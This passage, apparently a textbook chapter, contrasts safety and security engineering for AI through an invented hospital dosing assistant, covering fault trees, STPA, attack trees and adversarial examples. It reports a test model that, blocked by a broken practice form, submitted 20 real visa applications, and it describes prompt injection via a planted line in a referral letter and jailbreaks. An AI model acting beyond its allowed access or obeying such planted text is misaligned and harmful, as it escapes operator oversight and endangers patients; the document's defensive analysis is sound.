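# Safety Hazards, Security Threats and the Sharing of Incident Reports

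## Two engineering communities and what each means by failure

Safety engineering keeps systems from accidentally harming people, property or the environment, while security engineering defends systems against people who mean to attack or abuse them. Artificial intelligence (AI) needs both. A medical chatbot, for example, can give dangerous advice because its training data were poor or because someone tampered with what it reads. The two kinds of engineer differ in their training, their methods and their customs about who may hear of a failure. Safety engineers tend to publish reports of accidents so that others can avoid repeating them, while security engineers tend to keep a weakness quiet until someone has fixed it. An AI failure may concern either community or both, and the person who first reports it often cannot tell which.

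### Where the communities come from

Accident prevention developed in industries such as aviation, energy and chemicals, where equipment could kill people nearby. In *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), an essay collection they edited, Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe how safety practitioners based their defences on earlier accidents. From the 1980s, researchers studied the organisations that ran the equipment as well as the parts that broke.

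Security has different origins. Until the end of the Cold War it mostly meant protecting the state from foreign enemies, and civilian firms worried about it mainly where they contributed to military defence. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made it a much larger concern for airports and other hazardous industries. Computer security applied the same concern to information. Its standard aims are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the system keeps working).

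The two groups still work largely separately. Airport screeners and airport safety staff have different training and use different technology. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that states negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and that rules on sharing information developed differently for each. American funding for AI research was also divided. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, which the defence research agency DARPA funded under a separate programme.

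### Six terms and an invented hospital

An invented example illustrates the terms used in this section. Developer A trains a general-purpose language model. Integrator B builds an assistant on it that reads a patient's record and suggests a medication dose. Hospital C uses the assistant, and a pharmacist there checks each suggestion before anyone gives the patient the drug.

Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a child weighs 20 kilograms, or 44 pounds. The child should get 300 milligrams. If the record lists the weight as 44 with no unit, and the assistant treats it as kilograms, the assistant will suggest 660 milligrams.

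The unlabelled weight is a *hazard*, a state or set of conditions that can lead to harm without anyone intending it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a contributor to Bieder and Pettersen Gould's collection, defines a hazard more strictly, as a state of the system itself that its designers can control and that leads to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst. By her definition, flying too close to a mountain is a hazard to an aircraft, but the mountain itself is not.

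A *threat* is a possible harmful act by someone who chooses when, where and how to act. An outsider might, for instance, hide a line in a referral letter telling the assistant to double every dose. If the assistant follows instructions that it finds in such letters, it has a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. (Security researchers call this particular trick prompt injection.)

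In practice, the safety and security terms overlap. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, allows that a threat can count as a kind of hazard, and Leveson treats hazard and vulnerability as basically equivalent. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a survey of 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, define both hazard and vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", and the only difference they record is who uses which word. They prefer the broader term *flaw*, which means a condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a stated or implied safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. If B's rules require the assistant to ask whenever a weight lacks a unit, and it suggests a dose anyway, that is a flaw even if nobody is harmed.

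If the pharmacist overlooks the 660 and the child falls ill, most people would call the event an *incident*. If the pharmacist catches it, the event is a *near miss*, because it could have become an incident but did not. Official definitions differ on these terms. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies near misses as "AI hazards", so the caught overdose is itself a hazard, whereas a safety engineer of Leveson's school would say it resulted from one.

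US law, by contrast, does not require injury in its definition of a cybersecurity incident. The event must endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without authorisation, or breach the law or security rules. The hidden line in the referral letter could qualify as soon as it reached the record. The missing unit probably would not, even if the child died. The glossary entry *Computer Security Incident*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar definition and a second one from systems engineering, which covers any "anomalous or unexpected event" in a system's life. The caught overdose is an incident under the second definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. This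 seems the right approach, because whether a collection should include near misses depends on what the collector hopes to learn.

### Two ways of drawing the line

According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, academic writers mostly distinguish safety from security in one of two ways. Some go by intent, so that safety concerns accidents and security concerns malice. Others go by the direction of harm, so that safety means protecting the surroundings from the system and security means protecting the system from its surroundings.

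Sorting by intent works for the missing unit and the doctored letter, but it works less well for an episode that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. By the end of August it had submitted 20 unfinished visa applications, none of which the department processed. Judged by intent, the episode is an accident, because there was no attacker. But it doesn't look much like a component failure, because the model tried another way to finish its task. Preventing a repeat means restricting where software can go, which is ordinary security work.

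The same month, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published guidance on such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official name for all AI. The guidance defines a *control incident* as significant actions by an AI agent that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The guidance also includes a case that is both. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction, the event is a control incident for the agent's developer and a cybersecurity incident for the other company.

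The two methods can also contradict each other. A criminal might use a working model to help make a biological weapon. This is a security matter by intent, because the criminal is malicious, but a safety matter by direction, because nobody has compromised the model and the harm flows outward from it. Raunak and Cihon (2026) classify such cases by direction in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop. They put attacks on AI in one category and group malicious misuse with malfunction in another.

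### AI safety and AI security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

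They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the number again, and if the two don't match, he knows something went wrong. The checksum catches accidental errors, but it doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum to match her version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

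Lin and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security are connected. An attacker who hijacks a car can cause a crash, and a predictable bias in a model gives an attacker something to exploit. Their medical examples are an AI system that misreads an X-ray because of an image artefact, and an attacker who corrupts training data to skew diagnoses. Sorting by intent works well for dividing up research, but it is less useful at hospital C on the day of the wrong dose, because the pharmacist sees 660 on the screen and doesn't know whether carelessness or tampering put it there.

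Qi and colleagues use both distinctions, describing the two fields' goals by direction and the typical causes of failure by intent. They argue that the difference in causes affects how engineers plan for failure. Accidental failures are fairly stable, so engineers with enough data can estimate how often each will happen. Attackers adapt, and a failure that would happen by chance once in a million uses may happen every time for someone who controls the conditions. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case.

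This explains much of the misunderstanding about jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Sceptics say that the bomb recipe a jailbroken model produces is useless, so no harm follows. A security researcher can answer that the guardrail was supposed to block the recipe and didn't, whether or not the recipe works. Intent is also sometimes unclear. Qi and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the kind of failure that casual users can cause by feeding a system provocative inputs for amusement.

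Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. A threat model states who might attack a system and what they want, know and can do. Khlaaf concludes that it is poorly suited to measuring the harm a model does to others, because its purpose is to protect the system. *SoK* (2024) instead divides safety from security by layer. It counts attacks on the model itself as safety failures and argues that security risks increasingly arise from the software around the model. *SoK* therefore treats a jailbreak as a safety failure, while Lin and colleagues treat it as a security problem.

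### One field or two

Some writers think the argument over boundaries is mostly unnecessary, since security is just safety with a malicious actor added. In Bieder and Pettersen Gould's collection, Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers define safety as a condition in which negative effects on people's objectives are unlikely, and define security by adding the word "intentional". Leveson makes an engineering argument using the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have been an effective control whether the bad command came from a saboteur or a software error. She says an analyst who has already searched for accidental causes needs to add only a few scenarios to cover deliberate ones.

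The opposing view focuses on practitioners. David Brooks and Michael Coole, in the same collection, compare corporate security with occupational health and safety and find limited synergies between their bodies of knowledge. Even Blokland and Reniers concede that the evidence differs, because accidents recur and so yield statistics, while attackers keep inventing new techniques. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's website, accepts that security may be a subgroup of safety but warns against making one community use the other's paperwork. Security staff can obscure the facts that matter if they demand attack documentation for a robot injury or a human rights complaint, and they don't find what they need in a general incident form.

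These positions are more compatible than they sound. Leveson's argument is about prevention, and it is hard to fault for a safeguard like the speed limiter. It offers much less guidance on whom to tell after a failure. An attacker does make a difference to that decision, because attackers can read reports too.

### Who holds the information, and who may have it

An AI system usually passes through a *value chain* of several organisations before it reaches a user. In the invented case, the chain runs from A through B to C. The pharmacist at C sees the wrong dose, B knows how the assistant reads records, and A knows how the model was likely to behave with a bare number. None of them can explain the event alone. The child is an *affected party*, someone harmed or exposed by an incident. Affected parties may be outside the chain. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports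 of AI flaws do not share them with others by default. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

*Need-to-know* is the rule that information goes only to those whose task requires it. Information about the doctored referral letter might go only to B's engineers, who can stop the assistant from acting on such text, and perhaps to A's. The OECD post explains that defenders lose little by discussing a vulnerability widely when attackers already know of it, but that the case for silence is stronger when very few people know, until someone has patched the affected systems.

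*Open reporting* means making failures known beyond the organisation where they happened, publicly or through a shared body. Bieder and Pettersen Gould observe that safety management and safety research aim for maximum openness, whereas security research may require its results to be kept confidential. If C publishes its near miss, every other hospital with the same assistant can look for weights without units. This practice rests on the assumption that a hazard stays the same when more people know about it, which is true enough for most accidents. It is less true of the missing unit, because anyone able to edit a patient's record could delete the unit deliberately, and C's report would have shown them the effect.

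## Analysing one system for hazards and for threats

The assistant at hospital C makes the same mistake whether a nurse forgets the unit after a child's weight or an intruder deletes it, but engineers would analyse the two cases differently. A *hazard analysis* systematically searches for ways a system can cause harm when nobody is attacking it, while a threat model starts with a possible attacker. Either method can produce a tree diagram and a probability. For this assistant, the two probabilities differ by a factor of thousands. All figures for the hospital are illustrative.

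### Listing how each part can fail

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) begins with the parts of a system. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and works out what each failure would do to the whole. For the assistant, the first few rows might look like this:

| Step | How it can fail | Effect if nobody catches it | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse enters weight | Number has no unit | Assistant reads pounds as kilograms and suggests 2.2 times the dose | Pharmacist |
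| Assistant reads record | Uses last year's weight | Dose is too low for a child who has grown | Pharmacist, if the screen shows the date |
| Screen displays suggestion | Shows the previous patient's dose | Dose is too high or too low | Pharmacist or nurse |
| Pharmacist checks dose | Approves without looking at the weight | An earlier error reaches the child | Nurse, sometimes |

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows why the analyst lists the ways parts can fail as well as the parts, using an example of two amplifiers. They run in parallel, and either can do the job alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so if they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But 5 per cent of amplifier failures are short circuits, which bring down the whole system even if the other amplifier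 works. To be cautious, the handbook treats another 5 per cent of miscellaneous failures the same way. The chance that a single fault stops the system is then 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the chance of losing both amplifiers independently. Similarly, the pharmacist at hospital C is a backup only for errors that a pharmacist can see.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own hospitals and has its own version of the method, described in the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*. DeRosier and Stalhandske, its lead developers, divide the work into five steps: define the topic, assemble a team, draw the process, analyse it, and choose actions and ways to measure their outcome. The team rates each failure's severity and frequency from 1 to 4, and a table converts the two ratings into a hazard score. The team then uses the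 National Center for Patient Safety's *HFMEA Decision Tree* to check whether the score is 8 or higher, and whether the step is a single point of weakness, meaning that its failure alone would cause harm.

This is sensible triage for accidents, but it works badly for the doctored referral letter from the invented case. A team would rate a fatal overdose 4 for severity. If nobody has ever tried the trick, the team would probably rate it 1 for frequency, even though that rating means only that no attack has happened yet. The resulting score is 4, and the assistant is not a single point of weakness because the pharmacist still checks every dose, so the team could reasonably stop there.

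Vesely and colleagues complain more generally that such tables can lead analysts to fill in forms instead of thinking. They also doubt that one person can survey a complex system. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

### A fault tree for the overdose

A *fault tree* shows how combinations of events can lead to one undesired event, called the top event. The analyst works backwards, asking what could cause the top event, then what could cause those causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

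Suppose the top event in a fault tree is that a child receives a harmful overdose. An AND gate below it has two inputs: the assistant suggests a wrong dose, and the pharmacist misses it. The wrong dose has an OR gate below it because any one of several faults could cause it, such as a missing unit or a misread drug name. Engineers call the smallest sets of basic faults that produce the top event *minimal cut sets*. One minimal cut set here is a missing unit plus a missed check. Every other cut set in this tree also includes the missed check, so the tree shows how much depends on the pharmacist even before anyone assigns probabilities.

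Now suppose the assistant gets 1 suggestion in 2,000 wrong and the pharmacist misses 1 wrong dose in 50. Multiplying the two gives

1/2,000 × 1/50 = 1/100,000.

At 400 suggestions a day, or 146,000 a year, the hospital should expect about 1.5 overdoses a year, compared with 73 without the pharmacist.

The multiplication is valid only if the two events are independent, and in a hospital they may not be. Suppose a tenth of all suggestions arrive on understaffed night shifts, when the pharmacist misses 1 wrong dose in 10, and at other times the pharmacist misses only 1 in 90. The average is still 1 in 50. But tired nurses also enter weights carelessly. If half of all wrong doses occur on those night shifts, the pharmacist will miss 1 in 18 of them overall, and the hospital should expect about four overdoses a year instead of 1.5. Engineers call the staffing shortage a common cause because it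 produces both the error and the failure to catch it.

A tree can also leave things out. Vesely and colleagues imagine an engineer who ignores events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and then adds enough backups to bring the calculated risk down to one in a million. The ignored events now account for most of the risk, which is about a hundred times higher than the engineer thinks. They say that naive calculations often produce absurd figures such as 10⁻¹⁶. A figure that low means the system will almost certainly fail in some way the analyst didn't consider.

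### Leveson's method

Leveson and Thomas (2018) object to both methods in the *STPA Handbook* because many accidents involve no failed component. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander's landing sensors produced brief false signals when the spacecraft extended its legs. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Hospital C's overdose could also happen without any component failing. The record contains the right number, the assistant multiplies it correctly by 15, and the pharmacist follows the written procedure.

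Their alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control. It has four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the assistant, one loss is that a patient dies or is injured, and another is that outsiders see confidential records. A hazard must describe the whole system, as in "the dosing system orders a dose outside the safe range for the patient's actual weight", rather than "the software has a bug". The analyst then negates the hazard to get a safety constraint, here that the system must order only doses within that range. A further constraint is that if the system fails to do so, someone or something must detect the bad order before the drug reaches the child.

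The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Pharmacy managers set the pharmacist's procedures, the pharmacist approves or rejects doses, and the ward gives the drug. Developer A and integrator B also belong in the diagram, because A can change the model and B can change its instructions. Each controller acts on its information about the thing it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call a *process model*. In the assistant's process model, the child weighs 44 kilograms. The pharmacist's may include the assumption that the assistant has already checked the unit. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a screen that shows the pharmacist the suggested dose without the weight used to calculate it.

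The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*, commands that would lead to a hazard in some particular context. Leveson and Thomas say there are exactly four kinds:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at hospital C |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to give a command | Pharmacist does not approve an antibiotic that a child urgently needs |
| Someone gives a harmful command | Pharmacist approves 660 milligrams for a child of 20 kilograms |
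| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Pharmacist approves the dose before the kidney test comes back |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Pump keeps running after the child has had the full dose |

The delayed antibiotic would never appear in a fault tree whose top event is an overdose.

In the last step, the analyst works out *loss scenarios*, the reasons each unsafe action might occur. The pharmacist might approve 660 milligrams because the procedure doesn't mention units, because the screen hides the weight, or because thousands of correct suggestions have made checking seem pointless. The analyst also asks how a correct command could fail to take effect, for example if the pharmacist rejects the dose but the rejection never reaches the ward. Beginners can get stuck at this stage. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal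 structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

STPA also considers attackers at this step. Leveson and Thomas add one question, whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or disclose each piece of information and each command. An analyst who already has "the record lacks a unit" as a scenario need only add "because someone deleted it". That supports Leveson's claim that deliberate causes add few scenarios to a good accident analysis.

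Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, also report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. These claims call for some caution, because they come from the method's developers, who refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which is also enthusiastic about STPA, calls it labour-intensive and treats cost as the main obstacle to its use. The claim about extra scenarios is easier to believe than the claim about cost, because FMEA tables list failures and have no natural place for software that does exactly what its specification requires.

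Researchers have recently started applying STPA to advanced AI. One hazard in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that a model's safeguards do not match its actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Hospital C would face this hazard if an update allowed the assistant to place orders itself while the only safeguard was still a pharmacist reading its suggestions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that itself uses a language model to perform STPA. Checking for the four kinds of unsafe action revealed hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. It also revealed a security problem, which is that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

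STPA does not produce a probability. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and tell analysts to include an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists. This approach will be familiar to security engineers.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

Lin and colleagues describe a security problem as having three elements: an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability. A threat model for hospital C must describe a specific adversary. One possible adversary is an outsider who wants a patient to receive a harmful dose. This outsider knows from B's advertising that the assistant reads referral letters, and can send one, but has no hospital login and cannot see the pharmacist's screen. A disgruntled employee, who may have a login and know the staff roster, would need a separate model. So would a thief who wants to sell patient records.

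US regulators already expect this kind of analysis for medical devices. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends what manufacturers should document before selling a device with cybersecurity risks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FDA generally expects threat modelling, a risk assessment and a design that makes the device harder to exploit, but does not mandate particular technical measures. The consulting firm Exponent (2026) advises manufacturers to analyse the device's surroundings too, because an attacker may reach it through a Wi-Fi router, a phone or another monitor in the room.

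An *attack tree* has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to achieve it below. In general terms, the outsider's tree might look like this:

- A patient receives a harmful dose (AND)
  - The assistant suggests a wrong dose (OR)
    - Change the patient's record, which requires a staff login
    - Put instructions in a document the assistant reads, which requires sending a document
    - Alter B's software before it reaches C, which requires access to B
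  - The pharmacist misses it (OR)
    - Choose a time when checking is weak, which requires knowing the roster
    - Make the dose look plausible, which requires some medical knowledge

The gates mean the same as in a fault tree, but the arithmetic is different. When rare accidents feed an OR gate, the analyst roughly adds up their probabilities, because any of them might happen. An attacker can choose the easiest route, so the analyst takes the smallest figure instead. If stealing a login takes 20 days of work, sending a letter takes one day and breaking into B takes 200, an attacker needs only one day to produce a wrong dose. Better security at B would not change that figure. Blocking instructions in letters would raise it to 20 days, and logins would then be the priority. In the fault tree, by contrast, making any cause of wrong doses less common would reduce the total probability at least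 a little.

### The same sum with an attacker

Suppose that the attacker can induce a wrong dose half the time and knows when the understaffed night shifts are. On those shifts the pharmacist misses 1 wrong dose in 10. The chance of success per attempt is

1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20,

which is 5,000 times the accidental rate of 1 in 100,000.

Most of the increase, a factor of 1,000, arises because the attacker causes the wrong dose instead of waiting for one. The remaining factor of 5 comes from timing. The accident calculation used the average miss rate of 1 in 50 because it assumed that wrong doses occur independently of who is on duty. That assumption fails here because the attacker makes the wrong dose coincide with the weak check. The common cause in the fault tree had a milder version of the same effect, since staff shortages put half the errors on bad nights, while the attacker puts all of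 them there.

Even 1 in 20 may be too low. It holds only if the pharmacist notices a planted error as easily as an ordinary one, and an attacker who picks a believable dose could get past the pharmacist more often. Attackers can also try again. With a 1 in 20 chance each time, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, provided that nobody reacts to the failures. But pharmacists would catch about six wrong doses during those attempts, so the hospital would have some warning if anyone connected these near misses.

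### Why past attacks are a poor guide

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that collecting more data, as an accident analyst does to get better numbers, can make things worse when the opponent is intelligent. They criticise a formula used at the US Department of Homeland Security, which defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage.

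The probability of an attack is hard to estimate partly because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail, and chooses the one in the middle. The two attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. If the attacker instead picks whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

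An attacker who waits until an attack is nearly certain to work will succeed more often than one who strikes at once. The probability that an attack succeeds therefore also depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait, which the formula leaves out.

These examples require the attacker to know something about the defender's analysis or defences. Brown and Cox's most striking example doesn't. They invent a record of past attacks of two types, A and B:

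| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B, but a defender who sees only the top row will strengthen defences against type A. Type A looks more dangerous only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, the success rate within each group will roughly double, although the defender expected the overall rate to fall to about a quarter. Recording ten times as many attacks wouldn't help, because the top row would look the same. A hospital could make this mistake if its log of attempts against its software records which trick people used but not how capable they were.

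Attackers can also do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of working and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. Either attack kills a million people if it succeeds and there is no defence against it. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. Under the standard analysis, the defender should protect against B because it is more likely to work. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40 per cent of cases where it won't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000 because it also reduces deaths when the attacker switches to A.

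Brown and Cox add that better information for attackers may reduce the danger. An attacker who can research both plans will find 28 per cent of the time that neither would work, and so won't attack. They describe this as the lowest risk to the defender, but by their own figures the chance of a successful attack rises to 72 per cent, from 60 per cent when the attacker can do no research, because every attack that goes ahead succeeds. Knowledge of strong defences may well deter people, but this example doesn't show that it makes the defender safer.

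### One guard and two targets

Splitting the defence was the better choice because the defender could not be sure what the attacker would do. A defender with only one guard can still hedge, as a small game shows. Suppose a hospital has one extra pharmacist, who can stop any attack on one ward each night. A successful attack would cause a loss of 10 on the children's ward and 4 on the adult ward, in whatever units the hospital uses.

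If accidents were the only concern and were equally common on both wards, the extra pharmacist should always work on the children's ward, where errors do more harm. But an attacker who notices this will go to the adult ward, and the hospital will lose 4. Always guarding the adult ward would be worse, with a loss of 10.

The hospital can do better by choosing at random. Let *p* be the probability that the pharmacist is on the children's ward. An attack there costs 10(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the adult ward costs 4*p*. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the hospital should make them equal:

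10(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, so *p* = 5/7.

The expected loss is then 20/7, or about 2.9, whichever ward the attacker chooses.

The hospital could safely publish the figure of 5/7, because an attacker who knows it still cannot raise the expected loss above 2.9. But an attacker who can read tonight's roster will always strike the unguarded ward, and the expected loss rises to 5/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 10, or about 5.7. That is worse than the 4 the hospital would have lost by always guarding the children's ward. A random defence therefore depends on keeping each night's assignment secret until that night is over, though the hospital can be open about the rest.

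### Random noise and chosen inputs

The gap between accidental and deliberate failure also exists in machine learning models, and researchers have measured it there. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after an attacker makes a change too small for a person to notice. Many researchers found these altered images, called *adversarial examples*, surprising because the same classifiers usually still labelled images correctly after much larger random changes.

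Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explained much of this with geometry. Treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes it. Gaussian noise moves the point by adding to each number a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier's errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary, at distance *d* from the original image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds *d*. Solving for the distance gives

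*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*.

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1 per cent of noisy images wrong, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. The formula for this distance does not include the number of dimensions, but the noise typically moves the image by σ times the square root of that number. The small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 3,072 dimensions, so the noise moves them by about 5.54. A change of just over 0.23 in the right direction always causes an error, while random changes of length 5.54 cause one only once in a hundred tries, because almost all of the random change is in directions that do not affect the classification.

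Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks closely matched the formula, even though real classifiers do not have flat boundaries. In one case, noise with a typical length of 31.4 led a network to mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the researchers accepted any wrong answer, they found one at 0.024, so the formula can make a model look safer than it is. They also cite a theorem showing that, for a given error rate, no other boundary shape leaves a typical noisy image farther from its nearest error than a flat one does.

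An engineer can therefore move errors farther away by reducing the error rate under noise, but the distance grows slowly. Doubling it from 0.23 to about 0.47 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Researchers have since used the same formula to build a defence called randomised smoothing. The system makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each and takes a vote. If 99 per cent of all such copies would get the same label at σ = 0.1, no change shorter than 0.23 can alter the result. The guarantee applies only below that distance, but it covers every such change, including ones nobody has thought of.

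The formula doesn't transfer directly to the assistant at hospital C, because the assistant reads text and there is no obvious way to add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a referral letter. But the lesson for testing still applies. Even if B tried the assistant on thousands of ordinary letters and found almost no errors, an attacker who searches for a bad letter might find one quickly.

### Whether to use probabilities at all

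Many security engineers conclude that they should not estimate the likelihood of attacks. The FDA takes this position for medical devices in its February 2026 guidance. In a passage quoted by the risk-management company Censinet, the agency says that nobody can use historical data or modelling to quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident in a "probabilistic manner". Censinet advises manufacturers to score how easily someone could exploit a weakness and how badly patients could be harmed, but not how often attacks happen.

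Ezell and co-authors, the risk analysts whom Brown and Cox criticised, argued instead that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it is the probability of an attack, a flood or a pump failure. In a reply to the criticism, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they make their estimates. He also complained that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems.

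Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for what only the attacker knows. A toy example is also enough to refute a general claim, even if it doesn't prove that anything else works better. Ezell had cited a DARPA project for early warning of political crises, which aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that crude models could come close to that target largely by predicting that current conditions would continue. Similarly, a hospital that has never been attacked could achieve excellent accuracy by predicting no attack tomorrow. But a model that relies only on the past in this way misses the start of every new conflict, which is when a warning would be useful.

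Brown and Cox make the stronger case, though they still accept some use of probability. They recommend modelling what attackers might learn, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across a range of plausible probabilities. The guard game works in much the same way. Ezell's side is right that a hospital with a limited budget has to compare accidents with attacks, even if it scores exploitability. Such a score is a rough judgement about whether an attempt would succeed and doesn't estimate how many attempts to expect.

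Hospital C can treat those two questions separately. It can measure the chance of success by hiring testers to attack the assistant and the pharmacist's check in a trial. If they confirm that 1 in 20 attempts succeeds, about 29 attempts a year would cause as many overdoses as accidents do. The hospital then only has to judge whether that many attempts is plausible. Someone who automates the letters could send 29 in an afternoon.

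## When safety and security requirements conflict

A fire door has to let people escape smoke and keep burglars out. If it has an electric lock, the designer must decide whether the lock opens or stays shut when the power fails. If it opens, people can leave a burning building, but an intruder can get in by cutting the power. If it stays shut, cutting the power does not help an intruder, but people inside may die in a fire. A designer working from a hazard analysis would choose the lock that opens, while one working from a threat model would choose the lock that stays shut.

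Builders often fit a bar on the inside of the door that releases the latch mechanically, while the outside handle stays locked. This works because the requirements "the door must open" and "the door must stay shut" concern people on opposite sides of the door, although neither specifies a side. Some of the conflict remains, because firefighters need to get in and a thief already inside can push the bar to let in an accomplice.

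The conflict between safety and security has had deadlier results in aviation. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside. The door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that an attacker would be in the cabin.

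### An override, an update and a log

Hospital C's dosing assistant has the same conflict in at least three places, including the emergency override. If a child stops breathing while the pharmacist is busy, the ward needs to release a drug without waiting for approval. But every route to an overdose in the hospital's fault tree involved a missed check, and the override removes that check. An attacker who could trigger it would no longer need a tired pharmacist to miss the error, so the chance of success per attempt would rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. The hospital can keep the override but limit it to resuscitation drugs and require a staff badge at the drug cabinet.

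Safety and security requirements can conflict over when to install an update. Integrator B has a fix that stops the assistant from obeying instructions in referral letters, but testing it properly takes two weeks. Menon and Vidalis explain in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that safety engineers must revalidate a critical system after a change, while security engineers need to patch as threats emerge.

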